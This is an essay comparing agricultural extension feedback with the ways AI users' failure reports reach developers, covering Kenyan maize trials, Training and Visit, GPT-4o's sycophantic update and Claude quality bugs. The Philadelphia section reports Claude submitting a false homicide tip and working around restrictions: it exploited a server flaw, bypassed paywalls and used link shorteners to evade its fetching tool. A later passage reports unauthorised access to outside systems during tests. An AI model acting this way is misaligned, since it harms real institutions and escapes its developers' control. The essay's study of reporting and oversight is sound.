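# What agricultural extension services teach about getting AI users' observations back to developers

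## What do agricultural extension services do, and why compare AI deployment with them?

An agricultural extension service is an organisation, usually public, that advises farmers and links them with agricultural research. Its local advisers, called extension agents, visit farms, run demonstrations and answer questions in person about seed, pests, soil and prices. The name comes from England, where a scheme of lectures away from the universities began in 1867 under the label "university extension", as Jones and Garforth recount in *The history, development, and future of agricultural extension*. By the 1890s, its travelling lecturers were covering farming too. "Extension" is still the common term, but many organisations now prefer "advisory services". In *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on such services worldwide, Davis, Babu and Ragasa connect the newer term with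 a less top-down approach that sees farmers as clients.

Extension services carry research results to farmers and are supposed to carry farmers' problems back to researchers. This feedback is information about how a technology performs in use, sent to the people who can change it. Companies that build AI models need the same kind of information from people who use the models at work and at home. Extension services have been trying to get it for a long time, and their record is useful partly because much of it is failure.

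### Why farm research needed a go-between

An experiment station is a research farm where scientists control the conditions, so its results strictly hold only for that farm. *Understanding extension*, a guide from the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), warns that a new crop variety may do well at a station but less well in a farmer's field, and that farmers sometimes discover problems the station missed in a recommendation. *Agricultural Extension*, Anderson and Feder's 2004 review of how such services perform, notes that farmers within a single area need different information because their soil, elevation, microclimate and means vary.

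A farmer's means can matter as much as the soil. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended that maize growers use hybrid seed, one fertilizer at planting and another when the maize stood knee-high. The advice was supported by station trials in which fertilizer and hybrid seed raised yields by 40 to 100 per cent. Duflo, Kremer and Robinson tested the package on ordinary farms in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya (*How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer*, 2008). Field officers measured out three small adjacent plots on each farm. By random assignment, one plot got the full package, one got only the later fertilizer, and the farmer worked the third as usual. At the end of the season, the officers and the farmer weighed the harvest from each plot.

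The advice was right about yields but still bad for the average farmer in the sample. The full package raised yields by 91 per cent on average, close to the top of the range from the stations, but the extra maize was worth 39 per cent less than the seed and fertilizer that produced it. Half a teaspoon of the later fertilizer per planting hole, with no hybrid seed, returned 36 per cent over the season, while the full teaspoon that official sources recommended lost 11 per cent.

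Only 37 per cent of those farmers had ever used fertilizer. That was partly a sign that the package did not pay. But in related work the same researchers offered farmers fertilizer at full price, with free delivery, immediately after the harvest, and the share using it rose by at least a third, which low returns cannot easily explain. Non-use is a very ambiguous signal, so somebody has to ask people why they leave a technology alone.

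Running trials on farmers' own land instead of at a research station narrows the gap but doesn't close it. *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020) analyzes trials of fertilizer packages for maize and soybean with 336 farmers in 48 villages of western Kenya. Villagers had nominated some of the farmers as good at their work, and the researchers chose the others at random. Farmers managed the trial plots better than their other plots, and standard yield calculations also correct for thin stands and sometimes leave out failed crops. The researchers estimated how much the gains depended on management, soil and the farmer's circumstances, then predicted what a representative farmer would gain in ordinary conditions. The predicted gain stayed high for maize but was no longer distinguishable from zero for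 soybean.

These are predictions from a statistical model because asking a farmer to try a package on an ordinary plot turns that plot into a trial plot. The difference between the two crops is perhaps the more useful finding, because no single discount would have worked for both. Agronomists often apply such a discount as a rule of thumb, for example that farmers can attain 5 to 30 per cent less than the potential yield.

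### A short history

Jones and Garforth date the first modern extension service to Ireland in 1847, during the potato famine. The British viceroy, the Earl of Clarendon, pressed an agricultural society to send travelling instructors into the most distressed districts to show small farmers how to grow root crops other than potatoes. The instructors reported to the society in Dublin every week, so from the start the service also sent information back from the field. In 1879 France started the first national service funded entirely by the state.

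The United States established agricultural colleges and research before extension. The Morrill Act of 1862 granted land to states so they could found and fund colleges of agriculture and "the mechanic arts", known as land-grant colleges. The Hatch Act of 1887 formalized experimental work at these colleges. The *Smith-Lever Act* (1914) then set up an extension service in which federal, state and county governments cooperate and the colleges do the work. Its stated purpose was "diffusing among the people of the United States useful and practical information" and encouraging people to apply it. The section that defines extension work, as now amended, covers practical applications of research, instruction, demonstrations and publications. Neither passage mentions farmers sending information back.

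That supports only limited conclusions, because a later subsection of the statute applies a Hatch Act provision on integrating research and extension to the same money, and a statute is weak evidence of what agents did day to day. American agents also belonged to the same colleges as the scientists, whereas Anderson and Feder note that in most developing economies research sits in separate institutes with separate management.

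According to Rivera and Cary's *Privatizing agricultural extension*, most countries founded their services only from the 1950s and 1960s onward, and richer countries sharply increased their spending after the Second World War, when a backlog of scientific findings had built up. New governments in former colonies commonly rebuilt extension under their own ministries. Around 1990 an FAO survey counted about 600,000 extension staff worldwide, 95 per cent of them in public systems. More recent totals are about a million, and the one from Davis and colleagues includes private advisers. The two large reforms since 1975 have been Training and Visit (T&V) and privatization. T&V, which the World Bank promoted, ran on fixed schedules of staff training and farm visits. Privatization in extension means any shift of funding or delivery from the state to farmers or firms.

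### The farm chain and the AI chain

Suppose a farmer's maize is failing because the recommended herbicide does not kill a weed in the field. The farmer tells the extension agent. If the agent has no answer, the agent asks a subject-matter specialist, in this case a weed expert, who supports agents and deals with researchers. A researcher can then look for a different treatment and change the recommendation. In the scheme Swanson draws in *Strengthening research-extension-farmer linkages*, the ministry of agriculture sets policy for research and extension and regulates the production and distribution of seed and farm chemicals.

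This chain is meant to carry advice down to farmers and feedback back up to researchers. FAO's guide lists three points for feedback: when researchers define the problem, when they test a recommendation in farmers' fields, and after farmers have adopted it. The extension agent in the middle answers both to senior officials, who expect agents to follow official policy, and to farmers, whose needs that policy may not fit.

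When the links are poor, according to Swanson, researchers run their trials without consulting specialists or farmers and then send over a report. The specialist turns it into a package of advice, usually without the training to work out whether it would be profitable. The package may then serve the government's aim of maximum production rather than the farmers' aim of earning income. Kenya's maize package looks very much like this, although Duflo and colleagues did not study how the ministry arrived at it. In a well-linked system, researchers, specialists and farmers start by jointly assessing farmers' resources and priorities, and they finish by testing the results on farms.

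Swanson suggests that specialists should make up 20 per cent of extension staff and finds that most systems have too few competent ones. The United States was well above that share in 1993, with about 4,000 specialists, 9,000 agents and 1,000 directors and support staff. Elsewhere, according to Davis and colleagues, the links between extension, research and farmers' feedback remain weak. The European Commission's *Agricultural Extension and Advisory Services in Low and Lower-Middle-Income Countries* (2024) repeats this conclusion, in nearly the same words, for many developing countries.

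The AI chain starts with a frontline user, a person such as a farmer, nurse or teacher who uses a technology in daily work or life and sees its failures first. Next there is often a deployer, an organisation such as a hospital or an employer that puts an AI system to use. Then comes the developer, which builds the model and can change it. Regulators oversee some or all of this chain, depending on the country.

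| Place in the chain | Farming | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Frontline user | Farmer | Nurse, teacher, office worker, person at home |
| Adviser near the user | Extension agent | Sometimes someone at the deployer, often nobody |
| Expert who deals with the makers | Subject-matter specialist | No settled counterpart |
| Those who can change the technology | Researcher | Developer |
| Regulator | Ministry of agriculture | Varies by country and by use |

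The two middle rows list the intermediaries, the people or organizations that receive observations, check them and pass them on. Farming has a profession for this work, whereas a person who subscribes to a chatbot at home has no one between them and the company.

A deployment observation is something a person notices about an AI system's behaviour in real use. A flaw report is an account of unwanted behaviour that the person submits so that someone can fix it, whether or not harm has occurred. An incident is an event in which the system's behaviour caused or contributed to harm. A nurse who sees that an AI tool has left a drug out of a summary has made an observation. If the nurse writes to the vendor about it, that is a flaw report. If the omission has already harmed a patient, that is an incident. Under-reporting is the gap between the failures that occur and those that people formally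 report.

### Where the two are alike

Almost no published work sets these chains side by side, so the likeness is an inference from separate evidence about each.

Agricultural technologies and AI both reach users whose circumstances vary more than any maker can foresee. FAO's guide tells agents that no single package of advice will suit all farmers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI post from April 2025, similarly says that one default cannot capture every preference when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, in every culture and context.

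That post was prompted by a failure that testing had missed. OpenAI had released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and then withdrew the update. OpenAI later explained that its offline evaluations had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the model in comparison tests had seemed to like it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had a similar experience later that year, when three bugs made Claude's answers worse. On his blog, Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's admission that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting". This was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, which hid the damage in tests.

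A case from spring 2026 comes closest to the farm problem. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks that its quality had dropped, but they described very different symptoms. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) attributes the complaints to three unrelated changes, each of which affected a different group of users on a different schedule. LeadDev reports that one was a bug that made the model discard its earlier reasoning mid-session. Another was an instruction that limited its responses to 25 words between steps. Anthropic wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it had resolved all three by 20 April. Users accurately described what they saw, but their complaints would have seemed contradictory to anyone who assumed a single fault, just as accurate reports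 from farmers on different soils can seem contradictory to an extension agent.

Users also have little direct contact with the makers. In farming, this is partly because farmers live in scattered villages, and only a small share of them ever deal with an agent directly. In AI, it is mostly because there are so many users, and no engineering team can visit 500 million people.

### Where they differ

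A developer can record use directly through usage logs, whereas experiment stations never had such a direct record of what happened in farmers' fields. According to the passage that Willison quotes, though, Anthropic's privacy controls restrict when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback, and this made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate. Logs also cover only the conversation itself, so they may include the lesson plan that a model wrote for a teacher but not how the lesson went.

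A developer can also change a model for everyone at once. Anthropic reversed the 25-word limit four days after introducing it, whereas a corrected fertilizer recommendation has to pass through specialists and agents to each village. A faulty change can spread just as quickly. According to FAO's guide, farmers commonly try a new practice on a small part of one field and compare it with the rest. When a chatbot changes for everyone at once, users usually have no old version to compare with the new one, so it is harder for them to show that anything got worse.

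Because of these differences, the record of agricultural extension can suggest causes to look for and designs to try, but only evidence from AI users could show whether they carry over. Some causes probably will not carry over. If farmers' reports were lost because villages were remote and agents were few, electronic channels may remove much of the problem. But if the reports reached researchers who had no reason to act on them, a faster channel would change little.

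## How do users' observations of AI failures reach developers today?

A person who notices an AI failure can press a rating button, write to customer support, complain in public, fill in a form or add an entry to a database. The developer can also search its own usage logs without hearing from anyone.

| Route | Who can use it | What it records | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating buttons | Anyone using the product | Thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer | Product teams, mostly as totals |
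| Customer support and in-product feedback commands | Users of the product | The user's own description, sometimes with the conversation | The developer's staff |
| Public complaint | Anyone | Whatever the person posts | Other users, journalists and, with luck, the developer |
| Flaw-report forms and bounties | Often anyone, but in practice mostly researchers | A structured description of a flaw | The developer's security staff or a coordinating body |
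| Public incident databases | Anyone, about any system | An event and the harm it did or could do | Researchers, officials, the public |
| Automated analysis of usage logs | The developer only | The conversation itself | Software first, then a few staff |

The easiest ways to report a failure are for people who use the developer's own product. A nurse whose hospital has built a model into its records system may have no rating button or support address, because the developer's customer is the hospital. The nurse can tell the hospital's IT desk, but the report reaches the developer only if someone there passes it on.

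### Ratings, and an update that users liked

A rating takes one click, so developers can collect many ratings. To judge a new model before release, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use.

OpenAI has also used ratings in training. During reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the company adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update because the model flattered users. According to an early assessment in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), several changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they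 weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The assessment adds that ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

So ratings helped to train the model and then helped to approve it. Because the model was trained partly on what users like, its good A/B test results are roughly what one would expect. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had vague doubts. They thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of the hands-on testers explicitly flagged it, and no test in the launch process measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against the good results, and it decided to launch.

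The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the following two days, and by Sunday these had revealed a problem that its review process had missed. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

Besides complimenting users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and gets an enthusiastic yes may well press thumbs-up, but that rating won't reflect any harm that comes later. Kenya's maize package failed in a loosely similar way, since it raised yields but lost money.

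OpenAI said the launch was "the wrong call". It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good, and it planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would give direct feedback before release. Both changes seem sensible, but one case cannot show how much weight testers' unease deserves, because OpenAI does not count the launches where testers felt similar unease and nothing went wrong.

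### Complaints in search of a cause

Written complaints contain more information than ratings, but tracing them back to a fault can be very hard. The two Claude cases from the previous section show why.

The Decoder, a technology news site, lists three faults behind Claude's worse answers in August and early September 2025: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Users could copy stray characters into a complaint, but those who got a slightly worse answer than usual had no specific error to report and may not have known that anything was wrong. The symptoms also varied by platform and model, which made the faults hard to pinpoint.

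When users report a fault, they can also give engineers permission to look at the conversation in which it appeared. That permission matters because of privacy controls like those that hampered Anthropic's engineers.

Developers also have to report back to the users who complained. On 12 September, in a public status page entry titled *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic told users that its engineers had identified the causes and put a mitigation in place for each, and that one of the faults had affected an older model, Opus 3. Five days later, more than a month after the first faulty answers, the company marked the incident as resolved and linked to a technical account.

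A single fault can also produce complaints that seem unrelated, as happened with one of the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints of spring 2026. When Claude works through a task, the system normally keeps its earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it made each edit. On 26 March 2026, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the system kept clearing it at every later turn of that session. Some users reported that Claude had become forgetful and repetitive, and others that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused both problems, because clearing the reasoning also prevented the system from reusing stored text, and reusing it makes requests cheaper.

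The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and employees who used the product. Two unrelated experiments hid it from staff. One ran only on internal servers, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version. Agricultural experiment stations have a similar problem, because their test conditions differ from those on farms.

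Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Some users are always unhappy, so a developer has to notice when the complaints change. The company eventually credited people who had used the program's feedback command or had posted "specific, reproducible examples online". Programmers are unusually good at producing such examples because writing bug reports is part of their job. A teacher who gets slightly worse lesson plans from an AI will find it harder to give such examples, so this route may not work as well outside programming.

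Much of the pressure was public. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Users also said that Anthropic's earlier responses had left them feeling "gaslit", and at least one said so after the company had published its explanation. Whether a public complaint gets noticed depends partly on who makes it, which has little to do with how serious the failure is. An executive at a large firm is more likely to get attention than a user with few followers.

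### Forms, bounties and databases

Some channels exist specifically for reporting flaws. A developer can publish a form or pay outsiders a bounty for finding flaws. Organizations that coordinate software security also take reports about AI, and several public databases collect incident reports from any source.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed twelve of these systems and found that they differ in almost every respect. The table below covers seven of them.

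| System | Whose AI it covers | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bounty | OpenAI's | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
| OpenAI content form | OpenAI's | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic form | Anthropic's | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google bounty | Google's | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| CERT Coordination Center | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
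| MITRE ATLAS | Any | All incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 | 19 | Yes |

Three of the four developer channels in the survey accept only vulnerabilities, which are roughly weaknesses that somebody could exploit. This excludes most of what a frontline user would notice, such as a model leaving a drug out of a patient summary, which is a dangerous error but involves no attacker. The fourth channel, OpenAI's content form, accepts safety incidents, but it is the only one of the four that neither coordinates with other organisations nor provides for public disclosure. Even some security flaws can be excluded. Google defines four kinds of attack through a model's instructions, accepts three of them in its bounty programme, and directs content violations to other channels.

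Longpre and colleagues write that reporting channels are hard to find, even for experienced AI researchers, many of whom did not know about the ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some developers have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion helps explain why many people post jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, on social media instead of reporting them.

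The forms also require different facts, use different categories of harm and set different terms for what the recipient may share, so a report written for one developer is little help in writing one for another.

Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model could plausibly have the same weakness. This matters most for flaws that affect many models, because whoever finds one has to work out which organisations need to know and fill in a form for each. Researchers approached Longpre and colleagues about this problem several times, and the answer was often to use more than one reporting system.

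Anyone can read a public database of AI incidents, but an entry is only as good as the account behind it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), describes cases in which Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident. The entry has an AI-generated summary, which gives the cause as a misconfigured test environment, and a second text explaining how the monitor classifies the event. A notice warns that none of this represents the official views of the OECD. An entry like this can help an official count and compare incidents, but it lacks the details an engineer would need to reproduce a fault.

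### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built a reporting system in response, also called FLARE-AI. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Experts who report flaws wanted a short form, but those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to sort and reproduce the problem. Developers, for example, said they need to know which model and version a person used, whether it was through a website or inside another company's product, and in what country. Most existing forms ask only for the name of the model or leave the rest to free text.

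The form tries to satisfy both sides by asking three yes-or-no questions at the start:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve sexual abuse material of children, real or synthetic?

The first two answers decide which later questions appear, so someone reporting an innocent error does not have to answer questions about attackers. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the normal process and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing or submitting such material can be a crime even as evidence. Only one of the twelve surveyed systems gave any guidance on this. A full report can have up to 30 fields, but only six are required.

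The person can then download the report and send it to whoever they like, or have FLARE-AI send it. Each report is in a machine-readable format so that recipients' software can sort it. If a report names a model, FLARE-AI adds the developer, relevant security teams, coordinating bodies and incident databases to a list of suggested recipients. The person chooses from the list, and a single submission goes to everyone chosen, some through direct software connections and others by official email. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports and does not ask for the person's identity. Several organisations have committed to connecting to it.

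Fear of punishment needs a different remedy, a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Someone who probes a model for flaws may break its terms of use, and may worry about losing an account or being sued. Longpre and colleagues call this protection essential for security researchers, and acknowledge that a better form does not settle the questions about liability.

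In principle, FLARE-AI addresses the delivery of reports well. No one has yet measured how it affects the number of people who report or how fast developers fix problems, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work. Their early evidence comes from sessions in which security researchers filed reports on flaws they had already found.

Ordinary users may find the form much harder than the testers did. The 49 experts who tested it came from developers, safety organisations, coordinating bodies, databases, universities, bounty platforms and similar institutions. None of the groups consisted of people who use AI in everyday jobs such as nursing or teaching. A security researcher knows the model and version, but an office worker who uses a model inside another company's software may not know which developer made it, and without that the form cannot propose the right recipient. The designers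 added more "unknown" options at the testers' request, which helps users finish the form but gives the recipient less information.

A form also cannot make its recipient act. If a developer has other priorities and therefore does not fix a reported flaw, better routing will at most let more people know about the flaw.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved homicides. It indicated that it might have information about a murder listed on the site. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), Anthropic had asked the model to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them.

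The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The department heard about it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days after the event, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police then searched the site's records and found the submission. In its statement, the department said that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

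Two days later came Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It describes four kinds of behaviour:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of the model's own tool for fetching web pages

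Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. In most of them, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. The company briefed the White House, notified each agency and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

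The evidence sat in the tip records for almost three months. The spam filter kept a false lead from the investigators, so nobody had reason to ask where the tip came from. An officer who had read it would probably have taken it for a prank. Almost every route in the first table requires the observer to know that an AI system was involved, and most require the observer to know whose it was. In this case, only the developer, which had run the test, could know both.

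### Do logs make reports unnecessary?

The Philadelphia case supports what is probably the strongest objection to comparing AI with agricultural extension. Developers have usage logs, which experiment stations lacked, and software can read them at a scale no reporting system will match. If the failures are already in the logs, asking users about them seems like a waste of time.

Logs show how often something happens, which reports cannot do because nobody knows how many people saw the same failure and didn't report it. Logs also include people who would never fill in a form. A user who asks the same question three times, or types "that's wrong", leaves evidence of a possible failure without meaning to report anything.

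In 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for cases like those in the OECD entry, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems during a test. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those, which were more than any organisation could review with human readers.

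But the first search had missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff found the transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The wider search then found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The method worked once the company knew how widely to search, which it learned partly because it was preparing to show the files to an outsider.

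These transcripts also came largely from Anthropic's own testing and training, so privacy was not an obstacle. The company's engineers found in 2025 that privacy did get in the way with customers' conversations. Software can reduce this problem by reading the conversations and showing staff only totals. Staff then learn how common a failure is, but they don't get the detail they need to reproduce it unless a user shares the conversation.

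A more basic difficulty is that someone has to recognise a failure before software can count it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, make this requirement explicit. They ask how long a developer should test a system before the chance of meeting a new kind of failure is acceptably small. The classic tool for such questions is the Good-Turing estimator, which can also estimate the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees will belong to a new species. In its simplest form:

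*chance of a new kind of failure next time ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ sessions observed*

If a developer has watched 1,000 sessions and seen twelve kinds of failure only once each, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is about 1.2 per cent. Intuitively, many one-off sightings suggest that many more kinds are still unseen.

The simple formula suits a developer who fixes the number of sessions in advance. A developer who keeps checking the estimate and stops when it looks low enough will sometimes stop too early by chance. Li and colleagues therefore construct an upper bound that remains valid whenever the developer decides to stop. The developer chooses ε, the acceptable chance of a new failure in the next session, and α, the acceptable risk of being wrong about that chance. The method then guarantees, with probability at least 1 − α, that the true chance is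 below ε when testing stops. On records of real work by coding agents, it gave tighter bounds than a Good-Turing method that also allows for repeated checking.

The calculation depends on two judgements about every session: whether the output contains a failure, and whether that failure is of a new kind. Li and colleagues require the recorded output to contain enough information to make both. This is often reasonable for code, because one can run the program, but much less so for the nurse's summary. If the omitted drug appears only in a paper chart, the transcript shows a request, a fluent answer and perhaps a thank-you. Collecting more such transcripts will not bring this failure into the estimate of unseen failures, because every session looks like a success. Li and colleagues allow another AI model to do some of the labelling, with corrections for its mistakes, but those corrections still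 require someone to find out the truth in a sample of cases.

A log may record exactly what a user did without showing why. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default "effort" in Claude Code, which sets how long the model thinks before it acts. Some users had complained of long waits, and in internal tests the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable on most tasks. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices to make the setting easier to find and change, yet most users kept the new default. Anyone looking only at the logs could have taken this for satisfaction, but keeping a default is as ambiguous a signal as not using fertilizer was in western Kenya. More customers told the company that they would rather have the more capable setting and choose less effort for simple tasks, and on 7 April it reversed the change.

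A log ends with the conversation, so it also doesn't record harm that comes later. A tenant might follow a chatbot's advice about a rent dispute and lose the flat three months later. The tenant can report the outcome if they connect it with the advice and know where to write.

Developers may not learn of an error from reports or logs if the user never notices it. The sender of a translated letter may overlook a small mistake and so not flag it with a rating, and the developer's software may fail to detect it. The recipient is most likely to find the mistake but is often not a user of the product. A patient whose doctor relied on a faulty summary, or a job applicant whom an automated screening tool rejected, is in the same position. These people have no conversation to submit or rate, and they may not know that a model was involved.

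Developers can use logs to measure how common a failure is once somebody has described it, and to find actions, like the Philadelphia tip, that no outsider would have traced to a model. But when an error's consequences appear outside the conversation, developers still depend on someone who sees them to report them.

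## Why did so few farmers' observations influence research?

Extension agents worked among farmers who saw agricultural technology fail, yet researchers seldom changed their work in response. Training and Visit (T&V) is the best case to study because its designers knew about this problem and planned a way for farmers' difficulties to reach researchers. Even so, the system gave farmers little influence.

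### The planned route

*Vulgarisation agricole* (Benor and Harrison, 1977), a French-language World Bank manual on the system Benor had devised, warns that research becomes too academic when no information comes back from the field. It also says that an agent at the time might be responsible for more than 2,000 farms, often without a vehicle, while having to collect statistics and perform other official duties. Agents often concentrated on the largest farms, partly because these farmers could help them find housing.

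Under T&V, an agent typically served 500 to 800 farm families, divided them into eight groups and kept to the same timetable every fortnight.

| Day | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | Visit groups 1 to 4, one a day | Visit groups 5 to 8, one a day |
| Friday | Training by subject-matter specialists | Meeting with the supervisor |
| Saturday | Extra visits, field trials, paperwork | Extra visits, field trials, paperwork |

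In each group the agent worked mainly with contact farmers, villagers who agreed to try the advice on their own land and explain it to up to ten friends, relatives or neighbours. Benor and Harrison did not want agents to pick the most progressive farmers, because neighbours tend to see such farmers as exceptions and ignore their example.

At the Friday sessions, specialists taught 30 to 40 agents at a time the three or four most important points for the coming fortnight, and agents could tell the specialists about problems they had seen. The supervisor's meeting was smaller and less structured, and any problem left unsolved there went to the specialists at their next session. Specialists were supposed to spend a third of their time visiting research centres and doing research themselves, including telling researchers about farmers' practical problems. Joint committees of researchers and extension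 officials were to note the problems that needed research. Anderson and Feder also mention a workshop with research staff every season.

The manual reproduces a page from an agent's diary in West Bengal, dated 24 November 1975. The agent had met eight contact farmers and talked about potatoes and wheat, and wrote under "problems encountered" that irrigation water was not arriving on time. The supervisor then used personal contacts to get an irrigation engineer to send the water, and a specialist advised on which wheat to use if farmers had to sow late. The system worked well in this example, though its promoters chose which page to print, and solving the problem did not require any researcher to change anything.

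Observations had to go through more steps to reach a researcher, and far fewer could get through. Each agent visited eight groups of farmers, so the 30 to 40 agents in a Friday class had visited 240 to 320 groups between them. In one day they had to report what they had seen and learn the next messages well enough to repeat them back. Benor and Harrison expected the committee members to have other jobs and probably too little time, so they proposed that senior specialists do the preparatory work.

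### What T&V cost and what it changed

Sources differ on how far T&V spread. Anderson and Feder write that the World Bank promoted it in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995, while *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* gives over 50 developing countries between 1975 and 1998. T&V was the Bank's standard extension model. Purcell and Anderson (1997), in *Agricultural Extension and Research*, reviewed the Bank's projects of the 1980s and early 1990s and found that 90 per cent of those devoted entirely to extension used it.

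T&V cost about 25 to 40 per cent more than the systems it replaced, mainly because it needed more agents. Anderson and Feder conclude that its seasonal meetings improved contact with researchers but gave extension little influence over research priorities. Purcell and Anderson also found that links with research were generally weak. Although one of T&V's aims was to use farmers' feedback, they argue that its hierarchy and fixed messages did little to change the habit of writing recommendations from the top down.

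These are reviewers' judgements, and neither review counts how many of the problems farmers raised led to changes in a research programme. The two reviews share an author, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it first appears. Still, both were written by people working for or with the institution that had paid for T&V, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failure. Purcell and Anderson report very good results from projects in Thailand and Mexico that emphasised farmers' participation, so weak feedback was not inevitable.

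T&V ended mostly for lack of money. When the World Bank stopped paying, governments went back to their earlier, smaller budgets, which could not support the larger staff. Salaries are fixed, so managers facing such cuts save first on vehicles and field trips, and agents then hear less from farmers.

### Kenya and Haryana

Kenya is one of the few countries where anyone followed the same farms long enough to judge T&V properly. The World Bank introduced the system there in 1982 as a pilot in two districts, and it soon covered about 90 per cent of the country's arable land. An explicit goal of the system was to bring farmers' problems to researchers' attention.

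*Agricultural Extension: The Kenya Experience* (Gautam, 2000) evaluated the programme for the Bank's evaluation department. In 1997, Gautam's team returned to farm households that had been surveyed in 1982 and 1990, to compare the same farms over 15 years. The team also surveyed extension staff and drew on separate assessments in which farmers discussed the service. Gautam tested whether farms became more efficient or more productive where there was more extension.

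Agents were supposed to make regular field visits to 10 to 15 per cent of farmers every fortnight, or to 20 to 30 per cent every month. Gautam found that only 7 per cent of contact farmers, and 2 per cent of all farmers, regularly met an agent at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. The 1990 survey had shown similarly low contact, so this was not just a late decline.

In 1996 the World Bank suspended its payments, and the lack of funds seriously disrupted field work for almost the whole year. Yet 60 per cent of contact farmers and 88 per cent of other farmers noticed no change in the service. Farmers who didn't notice the disruption had probably not been telling agents much before it.

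The advice also didn't match what farmers wanted. They wanted help with complex practices, but agents mostly repeated simple messages, especially about maize, as they had before 1982. Poorer farmers asked for cheaper technologies, marketing advice and information about crops that richer farmers didn't grow. Their requests may never have reached anyone above the agents, but Gautam also suggests that agents may have lacked the skills to teach more complex practices.

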